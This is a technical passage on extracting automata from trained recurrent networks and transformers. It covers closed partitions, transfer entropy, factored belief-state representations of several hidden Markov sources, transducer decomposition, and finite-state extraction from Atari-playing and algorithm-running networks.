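Transfer entropy measures such a benefit. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) defines it as the amount by which knowing one variable's present state reduces uncertainty about another's next state, once that other variable's present state is known. For a network that reads symbols, the measure should also take the present symbol as known. Let A be the parity of the a's, B the parity of the b's, x the symbol and A′ the next value of A. The transfer entropy from B to A is then the conditional mutual information

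I(A′; B | A, x).

The transfer entropy is zero for the correct two-parity machine. Suppose instead that a network really does stay at EE on a, and that a's and b's arrive at random with equal frequency. In the long run, the network spends 40% of its time in EE, 30% in EO, 20% in OO and 10% in OE. If A is even and a arrives, A stays even with probability 4/7, but someone who also knows B can predict A's next value with certainty. The transfer entropy from B to A is therefore about 0.34 bits per symbol.

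Measuring transfer entropy on the network distinguishes a fault in the network from a fault in extraction. If the network updates correctly but the extracted table is wrong, the measured transfer entropy is still zero.

Using the whole hidden vector adds little to counting violations, because in a deterministic network the vector always determines the next block. Adding one candidate part at a time is more informative because it shows where any outside influence comes from.

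The record of past blocks can also reveal a failure. Write B now for the block at the present step, B′ for the next block, and P for all earlier blocks. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) uses the chain rule for information to relate these. For a system whose full state h determines the probabilities of what comes next, it gives

I(B′; h | B) = I(B′; P | B) + I(B′; h | B, P).

None of these terms can be negative. If earlier blocks improve the prediction, the full hidden state must improve it too, and the map is not closed. The full hidden state may also improve the prediction when earlier blocks do not, because it may contain useful information that they do not reveal. In an RNN, the researcher would draw symbols independently and apply this separately for each current symbol.

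A part that fails this check alone can still belong to a larger part that passes. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) points out that a set of large-scale variables may be jointly more independent of the underlying system than its members are individually. In the counter modulo 4, for example, updating the upper binary digit requires the lower one, but updating both digits together requires nothing outside the pair except the input.

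Prediction covers only the combinations that occur in the data. A more direct check is to replace one part of the hidden vector with the same part from another run, then continue with the original input.

Suppose a network stores the parities of the a's and b's in separate units. After it reads the string b, the number of a's is even and the number of b's is odd. A researcher then replaces the value of the unit for the b's with its value from a run in which their number was even, and feeds the network an a. The parity of the a's should become odd, as it would without the swap. If the network really stays at EE (even a's, even b's) on a, that parity will remain even. The researcher should also check that the unit for the b's continues as it did in the run its new value came from.

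Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, distinguish prediction from intervention in a similar way. They call a large-scale description causally closed if setting its variables guarantees particular large-scale outcomes. In their example, the result of a program that runs c = a + b depends on the values of a and b but not on the electrons in the transistors. They warn that states defined by prediction reliably show the effects of interventions only when the whole system is observed. Observing everything is easier in an RNN than in a brain, because a researcher can record and change the entire hidden vector.

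A swap can also create a hidden vector that never occurs naturally. If the network has a third unit for the total, changing only the unit for the b's makes the three values inconsistent. If the network then fails, the reason may be that this vector lies outside the regions it normally uses. The researcher would need to change the total as well, or first find directions in hidden space that move one part without disturbing the other.

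### Independent parts can be correlated

Two parts can evolve independently and still be correlated, because they read the same input. In a string of n symbols, the numbers of a's and b's add up to n, so at any fixed position the parity of the a's determines the parity of the b's. Comparing hidden vectors after exactly ten symbols would show a perfect correlation between the two parts, even though neither part's state affects the other's.

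This also affects the swap. If two runs have reached the same position and agree on the parity of the a's, they also agree on the parity of the b's, so swapping the part that tracks the b's changes nothing. To avoid this, one run should be an odd number of symbols longer than the other. Adding a third symbol that changes neither parity would also break the fixed relation between position and the two parities.

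Two parts can also be statistically independent without evolving independently. If a counter modulo 4 starts in a random state, its two binary digits are statistically independent at every step, but each update of the upper digit depends on the lower one. A low correlation between the parts therefore does not establish independent evolution, which requires that each part's next state depend only on its own present state and the input symbol.

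Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, use conditional probabilities in this way to decompose transducers whose transitions and outputs may be random. They introduce "intransducibility", a measure that detects when a machine updating step by step could not have generated a set of variables from its inputs. In one example, separate transducers track an agent's horizontal and vertical positions on a grid. Both read the same movement commands, much as the two parity machines read the same string.

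The framework also shows how the choice of parts changes the mathematics. When transducers run side by side, the matrix for the whole is the Kronecker product of their matrices, which applies each matrix to its own part. Let N be the 2 × 2 matrix that exchanges even and odd, and let I be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged.

| Parts | Matrix for a | Matrix for b |
|---|---|---|
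| a's and b's | N ⊗ I | I ⊗ N |
| a's and total | N ⊗ N | I ⊗ N |

Both rows describe the same machine. Specifying the outputs in advance can determine which row to use, since a designer who wants separate outputs for the a's and the b's will use the first. But it does not determine which coordinates a trained network uses internally. Boyd and colleagues also restrict their analysis to arrangements without feedback between transducers.

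### Approximately closed partitions

Trained networks rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so a useful test needs to allow for noise, and Markov chains provide a way to do this. If the symbols arrive at random, the state of an automaton becomes a Markov chain, in which the present state determines the probability of each next state. A partition is strongly lumpable if any two states in a block have the same total probability of moving to each block. The blocks then form a smaller Markov chain. Under weak lumpability, the blocks need to form a Markov chain only for some starting distributions. Rosas and colleagues connect their notions of closure to lumpability and expect this to help in estimating closure from data.

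Every closed partition is strongly lumpable when the symbols are drawn independently, but some lumpable partitions are not closed. Grouping the two-parity states by how many counts are odd gives {EE | OE, EO | OO}. If a and b are equally likely, both states in the middle block move to EE half the time and to OO half the time. The partition is therefore lumpable, but it is not closed, because a takes OE to EE and EO to OO.

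The agreement also depends on how often each symbol arrives. If a arrives 60% of the time, OE moves to EE with probability 0.6 and EO with probability 0.4, so the partition is no longer lumpable. Averaging over symbols can make two states look interchangeable when their transitions differ. A test for independent parts should therefore compare transition probabilities separately for each symbol.

For each cluster of hidden vectors and each symbol, one can measure how often the network moves to each block. Suppose that when the network reads an a, 97% of the vectors in the EE cluster move to the block for odd a's, compared with 99% in the EO cluster. The difference measures how much the parity of the b's affects this update. If both figures were 97%, the update would still sometimes fail, but equally often for either parity of the b's. Counting violations alone would barely distinguish the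 two cases.

If the clusters behave as a Markov chain and the transition probabilities of states in the same block differ by at most ε, the probability of any event involving the next n blocks changes by at most nε. This bound on the total error is useful for short strings, but with ε at 0.02 it reaches 1 after 50 symbols and is no longer informative.

Approximate closure is safer for reset machines than for permutation machines. A reset machine that stores only the last symbol recovers from a mistake at the next correct update, so with 1% errors per update it remains about 99% accurate on strings of any length. In a permutation machine such as parity, each mistake affects every later state.

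### Groups that a classifier can read

*Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows why groups in hidden space need a separate test for closure. The researchers trained RNNs on about 500 randomly generated regular languages, whose minimal DFAs had up to 14 states. For each language they generated 1,000 training strings, half of them in the language. They then trained classifiers to read the current state of the minimal DFA from the network's hidden vector.

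Linear classifiers did as well as non-linear ones, but neither kind predicted the individual states very accurately, and accuracy fell as the DFAs became larger. Michalenko and colleagues then merged DFA states into groups. At each step they tried merging each pair of groups and kept the merger that gave the classifier the highest accuracy.

Merging states makes classification easier even when the groups are meaningless, so the researchers compared their mergers with random ones. Their mergers did better, and a few were usually enough to reach 90% accuracy. In a language of simple email addresses, for example, an early merger joined two states in which the automaton reads runs of the letters a to d at different places in the address. In a language of dates, the method often joined states at the same position in the string.

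These groups need not be closed, because the method chooses them by how easily a classifier can identify them. Michalenko and colleagues allow the merged automaton to be nondeterministic, so a group may have several possible next groups on the same symbol, whereas in a closed partition it would have only one.

They also measured transitional accuracy, but this does not test closure either. Let d(h) be the DFA state that the classifier reads from the hidden vector, and let α(q) be the group that contains state q. The measure checks how often the classifier assigns the next hidden vector to the group

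α(δ(d(h), x)).

The calculation uses the individual state d(h) to find the next group, so with a perfect classifier every grouping would score 100%, including {EE, OE, EO | OO}, which is not closed. Testing closure would require predicting the next group from the current group and the symbol alone.

A network also cannot solve the whole task using only such groups, because it must keep all the states of the minimal DFA distinct to be correct on every string. Michalenko and colleagues suggest that the email network used the same part of hidden space for runs of letters wherever they occurred. The network might still have stored the position less visibly, or it might have made mistakes on some strings. Even large non-linear classifiers never fitted their training data perfectly, which suggests that some hidden vectors for different states overlapped.

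Llarena (2024), in *Automata in Space*, studied much simpler languages, where grouping by output is enough. The tasks were parity, OR (strings with at least one 1) and AND (strings with no 0s). Llarena trained simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs with at most three hidden units on every string of up to 12 symbols. The networks made no errors on 100 test strings of 19 to 24 symbols.

Plots of the hidden vectors often showed more separate points than the DFA had states. The extra points gave the correct output, so Llarena treated points with the same output as equivalent. When the networks had a linear output layer, these equivalent points lay on a common line. Llarena also trained weighted automata for comparison, and their vectors followed the DFA without extra points.

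Each of these three languages has a minimal DFA with one accepting and one rejecting state. If a network is correct on every string, its current output therefore identifies the DFA state, and grouping hidden vectors by output gives a closed partition. Llarena acknowledges that automata theory uses a stricter equivalence, which compares outputs after further symbols, and leaves that test to future work.

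Even the two-parity machine needs the stricter test. If only EE accepts, grouping the hidden vectors by their current output puts OE, EO and OO in one block, because all three reject. That block is not closed, since reading an a takes OE to EE, which accepts, but takes EO to OO, which rejects.

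## Networks trained on several processes at once

In the tasks so far, the string a network has read determines one correct automaton state. But when a network predicts the next symbol of a partly random process, the same string may be consistent with several states of the process, so the network must track how probable each one is. Researchers can combine several such processes into one data stream, train a network on it, and check whether the network stores a separate record of each process. These experiments are the closest existing tests of whether trained networks keep independent parts separate.

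### A distribution in place of a single state

A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves between states at random and emits symbols as it goes. An observer sees the symbols but not the states that cause them. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, use an example with two states, here A and B. With every random choice set to even odds, it works as follows:

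- From A, the machine always emits a 1. It then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability.
- From B, it either emits a 1 and stays in B, or emits a 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability.

A 0 reveals that the machine is now in A. After that, each 1 makes B more likely.

| 1s since the last 0 | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
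| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| n | 1/(n + 1) | n/(n + 1) | n/(2n + 2) |

The machine has two states, but the correct prediction differs for every length of a run of 1s, so no finite automaton predicts perfectly. An automaton that treats all runs of 50 or more 1s alike comes within 0.01 of the correct probability.

If b is the probability of B, a 1 changes it to 1/(2 − b) and a 0 resets it to 0. This rule has the same form as an RNN's update, h' = f(h, x), with the distribution as the hidden state. The rows of the table are causal states, the probabilistic counterpart of Myhill–Nerode classes. Two strings belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that may follow. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) describes how to train RNNs to summarise what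 the past implies about the future, then divide the continuous summaries into discrete states that each lie within one causal state.

Trained networks appear to hold such distributions. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) reports that the hidden states of RNNs trained by Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, carry much information about the distribution. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open language models with long sequences, each generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. At the best layer, a linear map from the language models' internal vectors explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the correct distributions. When the researchers overwrote this information with an unrelated distribution, the language models' predictions became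 much worse.

### One joint distribution or several small ones

A distribution over d states has d − 1 free numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1. Two copies of the two-state machine running side by side have four combinations of states, so a joint distribution has three free numbers. If the copies are independent, two numbers are enough, one for the probability of B in each copy. Multiplying the copies' state probabilities then gives every joint probability. For example, if B has probability 1/2 in one copy and 2/3 in the other, both copies are in B with probability 1/3.

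The saving from using a separate distribution for each machine grows quickly with the number of machines. N independent machines with three states each have 3^N combinations of states, so the joint distribution needs 3^N − 1 numbers, while separate distributions need 2N.

| Three-state machines | Joint encoding | Factored encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 6 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
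| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |

Shai and colleagues ask which encoding a trained network uses. In the factored encoding, each machine's distribution has its own subspace of the network's internal vectors, and these subspaces are orthogonal (at right angles).

The factored encoding loses nothing if the parts are conditionally independent. To state this condition, let T^(x) be the matrix whose entries give the probability of emitting token x and moving from one combination of states to another. The parts are conditionally independent if, for every token,

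T^(x) = T_1^(x) ⊗ T_2^(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N^(x),

where ⊗ is again the Kronecker product. If the distributions start out independent, they then stay independent, and each follows a rule of its own:

p_n' = p_n T_n^(x) / (p_n T_n^(x) **1**).

The row vector p_n is the distribution for part n, **1** is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each new distribution depends only on that part's current distribution and the token. This is a parallel decomposition in which the parts hold distributions instead of definite states.

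### Five sources behind one stream of tokens

Shai and colleagues combined five sources in their main experiment. Three are copies of Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with no information and sees a 0 therefore gives the matching state a probability of 0.6, which rises to about 0.73 after a second 0.

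The other two sources, called Bloch Walks, each have an alphabet of four symbols. No finite-state hidden Markov model can generate them, but a predictor needs to track only two numbers for each. Tracking all five sources therefore takes 242 numbers jointly or 10 when factored, the same as for five three-state machines.

At every step the five sources emit one symbol each, and the researchers replace the five symbols with a single token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens, numbered arbitrarily, so a token's number doesn't show that it stands for five symbols or that other tokens share some of them. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer only to predict the next token in sequences of eight.

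The first test was to fit linear maps from the network's internal vectors to the correct distribution for each source. The maps recovered all five distributions accurately. This could not show whether the network encoded the sources separately or jointly, because a joint encoding would also pass. Each source's distribution is a sum of joint probabilities, so a linear map can compute it from the joint distribution.

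Counting dimensions distinguishes the joint encoding from the factored one. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and the researchers counted how many directions covered 95% of the variation. The joint encoding would need 135 directions and the factored encoding 10. The count was about 100 in an untrained network. During training it fell below 10, then settled at 11.

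Transformers used the factored encoding even when their internal vectors had 480 numbers, enough to hold the full joint encoding. The main network's vectors had only 120, too few for the joint encoding, so its result alone could not rule out lack of space as the reason. Longer sequences, of 33 and 101 tokens, made no meaningful difference.

To find the subspace for each source, the researchers varied that source's symbols while holding the other four sequences fixed. The five sets of vectors needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they shared few directions. This comparison cannot establish that the subspaces are at right angles, since two lines that cross at 45 degrees also span two dimensions. A separate measure, based on the angles between subspaces, showed that the overlap between every pair of sources fell sharply during training, though only for the two main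 directions of each source.

The separation was already present in the token embeddings, which varied in about 12 directions. Separate codes for the five alphabets would need two directions for each of the three alphabets with three symbols and three for each of the two with four symbols, or 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 in total.

These measurements all concern where the network stores information. They do not test whether each part evolves independently of the others, because a transformer has no update rule.

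### When one source drives another

In another experiment, Shai and colleagues linked the five sources in a one-way chain. The symbol one source emits selects the parameters for the next source's transitions and emissions. The sources are no longer independent, but the network's internal vectors again ended up spanning about 10 dimensions, and linear maps recovered all five distributions.

Conditional independence makes this possible. Each token contains the symbols from all five sources, including those passed down the chain. A predictor can therefore update its distribution for a later source without using its distribution for an earlier one. As a result, the correct predictor splits into parallel parts even though the sources form a chain.

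The same argument applies to feedback. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies random machines that read each other's outputs in a loop. The predictor sees all the outputs, so its distributions for the machines stay separate. In one experiment, each machine has three states and three possible outputs. The predictor must track nine combinations of state and output per machine, which takes eight numbers because the probabilities sum to one. N machines therefore need 8N numbers if each has its own distribution, and 9^N − 1 if they share a joint distribution. For five machines, that is 40 numbers compared with 59,048.

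Transformers trained on three, four and five of these machines matched the factored encoding to within one dimension at the 95% level. The joint encoding would have needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions, respectively.

Ehrlich and colleagues also tried the swap described in the previous section, replacing one machine's distribution with its distribution from another sequence. The network's new predictions closely matched those calculated for the altered combination, and the swap closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and a perfect effect. This is stronger evidence than a linear map because it shows that the network uses the information. But the test measured only the next prediction, and the swap did not work on every process they tried.

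They also prove that any pair of random streams can come from two machines in a feedback loop, so knowing that such a split exists tells us little about the streams. The split is useful only if the two machines are small. Similarly, splitting an automaton into parallel parts may barely reduce its size.

### When independence fails

The factored encoding loses information if a token links the sources in a way that the separate distributions cannot express. Shai and colleagues created this situation by passing the tokens from five independent sources through a noisy channel, which sometimes replaced a whole token with a random one.

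For a smaller example, suppose two sources each hold a random bit and a token shows both, but half the time the channel replaces the token with one of the four possible tokens, chosen uniformly at random. After seeing 11, an observer should give the combination 11 a probability of 5/8 and each other combination 1/8. Each bit on its own is then 1 with probability 3/4. Multiplying these probabilities gives 9/16 for 11, which is too low because a replacement affects both bits at once. If the first bit turns out to be 0, the token must have been replaced, so the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

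The researchers trained networks with eight levels of noise, from none to 50%. At every level, the number of dimensions occupied by the internal vectors first fell to about 10, as in the factored encoding, within a few hundred training steps. With noise of up to 5%, it stayed close to 10. With more noise, the vectors slowly spread into further dimensions, and the predictions improved.

Shai and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards factoring, since the networks pass through a factored stage even when it gives worse predictions than the joint encoding. A simpler explanation, that training reduces the largest errors first, may be enough. The separate distributions account for most of what is predictable, so the network would learn them before the correlations between sources, which are a smaller correction. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Under either one,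 a network may represent the parts separately for much of its training even though the process does not split exactly.

Hiding an output can also break independence. In an experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues, a predictor given the outputs of both machines in a loop needs 8 numbers, while one given only one machine's outputs needs about 22. The second predictor has to infer the missing messages, and each inference links the two distributions. Transformers trained on both machines' outputs used 16 dimensions on average, twice the minimum, and those trained on one machine's outputs used 27. Training on one machine's outputs led to more dimensions in all ten comparisons.

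### What the recurrent networks showed

Shai and colleagues also trained RNNs and LSTMs on the five independent sources. Linear maps recovered all five distributions from every network, but the number of dimensions depended on the network's design and size.

| Network | Numbers in the hidden vector | Dimensions used |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 32 | about 10 |
| RNN | 64 | about 16 |
| LSTM | 32 | more than the RNN of the same size |
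| RNN | 256 | closer to the factored than to the joint prediction |

Only the largest RNN could hold all 242 numbers of the joint encoding, so it provides the fairest test. Its representation was also closer to the factored encoding. The preference was weaker than in transformers, and Shai and colleagues leave open whether the architecture or the training process explains the difference.

The evidence for recurrent networks therefore covers only independent sources, linear maps and a count of dimensions. The results on right angles between subspaces, one-way chains, feedback, noise and swaps come only from transformers. This is unfortunate, because a swap in an RNN could also test whether the other distributions continue unchanged over later steps.

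### Taking a random machine apart

The experiments above start with separate sources and look for them in a network. Boyd and colleagues consider the reverse problem, in which someone has a large random machine and wants to find the smaller machines inside it. They work with transducers, which read inputs and produce random outputs. A transducer with memory r that reads x has a fixed probability

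T(y, r' | x, r)

of producing output y and moving to memory r'.

Two transducers combine as follows. T reads x and outputs y, and then U, with memory s, reads both x and y and outputs z. The probabilities multiply:

V(y, z, r', s' | x, r, s) = T(y, r' | x, r) · U(z, s' | x, y, s).

U reads T's output y but cannot read T's memory directly. The two run in parallel if U uses only the input x, and in series if U uses only y. The one-way chains of the Krohn–Rhodes theorem are the special case in which T outputs its memory. In the counter modulo 4, for example, T stores the lower binary digit and U the upper one.

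To reverse the construction, Boyd and colleagues need a test of whether a given set of variables behaves like a transducer. Their measure, intransducibility, adds up the following quantity over all time steps:

I(future memory and outputs; past | present memory, present and future inputs).

This quantity is zero if an observer who knows the machine's present memory and future inputs can't predict its behavior any better by also knowing its past. The algorithm then removes one module at a time.

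1. Start with the joint probabilities of all the output and memory sequences.
2. Find the smallest group of outputs and memories that has zero intransducibility when the remaining outputs serve as its inputs.
3. Remove this group and place it at the front of the list of modules.
4. Repeat with the variables that remain, until no further group qualifies.

In one example, a machine with memory r outputs random bits y, and r affects how likely each bit is to be 1. A second machine stores the parity of the number of 1s in y as its memory s, and its output z matches s 90% of the time. The algorithm receives y, z, r and s without being told how they are connected.

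The algorithm can remove z together with s because, given the present parity and all the 1s still to come, the past does not help predict the later reports. It cannot remove y together with r, because an observer can learn the present parity from the past, and knowing the parity helps the observer work out from the later reports which symbols were 1s. The algorithm therefore places the parity machine downstream and the random source upstream.

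If the memories are unavailable, a similar algorithm uses only the outputs. It checks whether a candidate module's past outputs help predict its future inputs once its past inputs are known. In the example, past parity reports add no information about later symbols, so y can be the input and z the output. The roles can't be swapped, because past symbols help predict later reports.

Boyd and colleagues did not apply either algorithm to a trained network. Both algorithms require the probabilities of long histories, which may be impossible to calculate in practice. The search can also take a long time, since ten outputs and ten memories give about a million possible groups. When several groups tie for the smallest, the method can return different modules.

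### Transducers and closed partitions

When the block is both the memory and the output of a deterministic machine, zero intransducibility is nearly equivalent to the partition being closed. If the partition is closed, the present block and the inputs determine all later blocks, so the past adds nothing and the intransducibility is zero. The converse is only partly true. If the machine starts in a known state and every string can occur, zero intransducibility guarantees that two states in one block that can occur after the same number of symbols move to the same block, but it does not guarantee this for other pairs.

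The two methods also require different inputs. The closed-partition test needs only a transition table and finds the parts itself. It finds all three parity partitions from the four states of the two-parity machine. The algorithm for transducers sorts variables that someone has already named. If the machine's state is a single variable with four values, the algorithm has nothing to sort. If the variables are the parities of the a's and the b's, the measure shows that each can update on its own. The same is true if they are the parities of the a's and the total.

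For random processes, Boyd and colleagues prove that if T and U are each the smallest possible predictor of their own outputs, their combination is the smallest predictor of both outputs together. Minimisation therefore cannot destroy this kind of split, although it can when a DFA gives only a yes-or-no answer. This holds only if the combined machine outputs y as well as z. If y is hidden, two memory states of T may lead to the same visible behaviour, and minimisation may merge them.

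### Components known in advance

In all the experiments on several processes, the researchers wrote the sources themselves. Fitting the linear maps requires the correct distribution for each source as a target, and varying one source at a time requires control over the other four. Counting dimensions requires neither, but it does not identify the parts, because ten dimensions could hold five distributions over three states each, two over six states each, or one over eleven.

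The choice of sources also limits what the main experiment shows. Shai and colleagues note that, for each of their five sources, the distribution to be tracked corresponds one to one with the probabilities of the next symbol, so a network that stored only those probabilities would have the same information. Balcells and colleagues addressed this by designing processes in which different distributions can give the same next-symbol probabilities. The language models' vectors contained the information needed to distinguish these distributions, but each prompt involved only one process.

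The output layer may also contribute to the factoring. It adds contributions from different directions in the network's final vector, then exponentiates the totals to get probabilities, which turns sums into products. The probability of a token from five independent sources is a product of five probabilities, so separate contributions from five subspaces suit this layer well. A network with a different kind of output might be less likely to factor its final vector.

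Shai and colleagues say that finding such parts without knowing them in advance will require new methods. Ehrlich and colleagues say the same, and add that one process may have several factored descriptions and that it is unknown which of them a transformer would use. Training a linear map to find the designer's components cannot show which description the transformer uses, just as a linear classifier gives no reason to prefer one pair of parities when a network stores all three.

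## Extraction from networks that play games and run algorithms

Researchers knew the right answer before they trained networks on the Tomita languages or on the processes that Shai and colleagues combined. Nobody has a list of the states that a good Pong player should have, so extraction from a game-playing network has to work without a known answer. The inputs are also images instead of symbols from a small alphabet.

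### Putting the discretisation inside the network

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) trained RNNs to play six Atari video games by reinforcement learning, where a network learns from its score rather than from correct answers. At each step, the network turns the screen image into a vector of features, uses it to update the hidden state, and chooses an action. To extract a Moore machine whose outputs are actions, Koul and colleagues had to make both the features and the hidden state discrete.

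They did this with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Each unit in the middle layer could take only the values −1, 0 and 1.

1. Train an ordinary RNN and record its features and hidden vectors as it plays.
2. Train one autoencoder to reproduce the features and another to reproduce the hidden vectors.
3. Insert both into the RNN, so that everything it sees or remembers passes through a discrete code.
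4. If the score drops, train the combined network to match the original network's action probabilities.
5. Let it play, and record each discrete state, observation, next state and action in a transition table.
6. Minimise the machine, and merge observations that always have the same effect.

The clusters are part of the network here, not just of the researcher's analysis as with a grid or k-means, so playing the game again shows how much discretisation worsens play. However, after step 4 the machine describes a slightly different network from the original. Koul and colleagues had to train an ordinary RNN first, because discrete networks trained from scratch never played Atari well.

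In a check on the Tomita languages, the method with 16 units in the middle layer recovered the minimal machine for every language except language 6, on which the RNN itself was only 99% accurate. For language 5, whose minimal machine tracks two parities, the table had 316 states before minimisation and four afterwards. With eight units, minimisation still left 115 states, and accuracy was 96%.

For Atari, Koul and colleagues tried four combinations of middle-layer sizes per game. The table gives the range of results.

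| Game | RNN's score | Discrete network's score | States before minimisation | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

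The losses came from rare moments that the autoencoders reproduced badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The discrete network did not press it, and the game timed out.

Some of the machines were small enough to read. In the Pong machine, the next state depends only on the observation, so the machine uses no memory. The Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine has only one observation, so it ignores the screen. It plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop of actions.

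The Pong and Bowling machines are simple enough to test for closed partitions by reasoning alone. Pong's is a reset machine, so every partition of its states is closed. Bowling's passes through t opening states and then loops through c states. Any such machine splits into two parallel parts, a counter modulo c and a counter that goes up to t and stops, provided that t is at least 1 and c at least 2. Both splits are genuine, but they arise because Pong's machine has no memory and Bowling's has no input, not because of anything specific to the games.

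### Why the small machines were misleading

Two of the same researchers soon doubted that minimal machines were a good way to understand a network's rule for choosing actions (its policy). In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that minimisation merges moments of a game that a person would see as unrelated. In Ms. Pac-Man, a single state covered frames from the start of the game, when rewards were everywhere, and frames from near the end, when only a few were left.

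Sparse transition tables may explain why the machines shrank so much. One of the Breakout machines had 1,898 states and 1,874 observations before minimisation, so its full table would have about 3.6 million entries. Play fills in only the combinations that occur, and with nearly as many observations as states, most of the table must have stayed blank. Koul and colleagues used a minimisation algorithm designed for tables with unspecified entries. It can merge two states as long as no recorded entries conflict, and states that rarely face the same observation have few entries that could conflict.

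Blank entries would undermine a test for closed partitions in the same way. If no observation occurs in more than one state, the test cannot compare two states' transitions on the same observation, so every partition passes.

Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the machine before minimisation and simplified only its diagram. They collapsed each unbranched run of states into a single arrow, which left the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. To test whether each decision mattered, they removed one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most common branch instead. They kept the change if the score held up.

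| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180 | 172 |

No decision points remained in any of the seven Atari games studied. The networks could play equally well with a fixed list of actions and no view of the screen. In Pong, one decision depended on a tiny difference between the ball's starting positions in odd and even rounds, but either choice won the point. Networks trained with a second reinforcement learning algorithm gave the same result.

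This result and the earlier finding about Pong can both be right, even though the minimal machine needs only observations and the pruned machine needs only memory. These versions of the games are deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same frames. A frame therefore identifies the time step and vice versa, and a player can rely on either one. Recorded play is not enough to determine which one a network depends on, because the two always change together. Finding out would require changing one while holding the other fixed, as in the swaps of hidden vectors described earlier for the two-parity network.

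The observations did matter in CartPole and Lunar Lander, which begin from random positions. A reader could understand the CartPole machine, which pushed left until the pole's velocity passed a threshold and then pushed right. The Lunar Lander machine kept almost all its decision points, and Danesh and colleagues could not describe it concisely. On Atari games with added randomness, different episodes passed through mostly different states. The researchers could not tell whether the extraction had failed or the networks had stored many separate action sequences.

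### Recoding the hidden state as numbers

In the Atari machines, each state is just a label. MIPS, a system presented in *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), gives each state a code of several bits or integers, then looks for formulas that update the code. It outputs a Python program.

MIPS first searches for the smallest RNN that performs a task perfectly on test data. It then simplifies the weights by changing the coordinates of the hidden space, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Next it groups the hidden vectors into clusters and looks for a pattern in their positions. If the hidden state is a single number with the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, these equal 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so MIPS can replace them with those integers. The same idea works for grids of points in more dimensions.

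If there are 2^b clusters, MIPS can represent them with b bits. It tries every way of assigning bit strings to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Two bits allow 24 assignments and three allow 40,320, but four allow about 20 trillion. Finally, it fits a formula to each bit or integer.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of numbers into another list. They left out any task that their RNNs had not learned perfectly, so the results measure only extraction. MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, with three attempts to guess each program from example lists. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11. GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current language models.

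MIPS failed in two main ways. Sometimes noise put a few points in the wrong place in the grid, so the resulting table had a few wrong entries and no simple formula fit it. In other tasks, such as finding the most frequent number so far, MIPS failed because the network used continuous quantities. MIPS also solved addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. The failure on modulo 6 is unfortunate for the question of independent parts, because 6 is the smallest modulus whose counter splits in parallel.

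### Two bits are not two independent parts

The best-known program from MIPS adds two binary numbers, starting from the lowest digits. The hidden vectors formed four clusters, which MIPS coded as an output bit and a carry bit. At each step, the program reads the next digit of each number. It sets the output bit to 1 if these two digits and the previous carry contain an odd number of 1s, and sets the new carry to 1 if they contain at least two. Michaud and colleagues used a formal verification tool to confirm that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

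This gives an exact transition table for a machine extracted from a trained RNN, and it is small enough to test by hand. Each state's label gives the output bit, then the carry.

| State | Next state if c and d are both 0 | if one is 1 | if both are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 10 | 01 |
| 10 | 00 | 10 | 01 |
| 01 | 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 01 | 11 |

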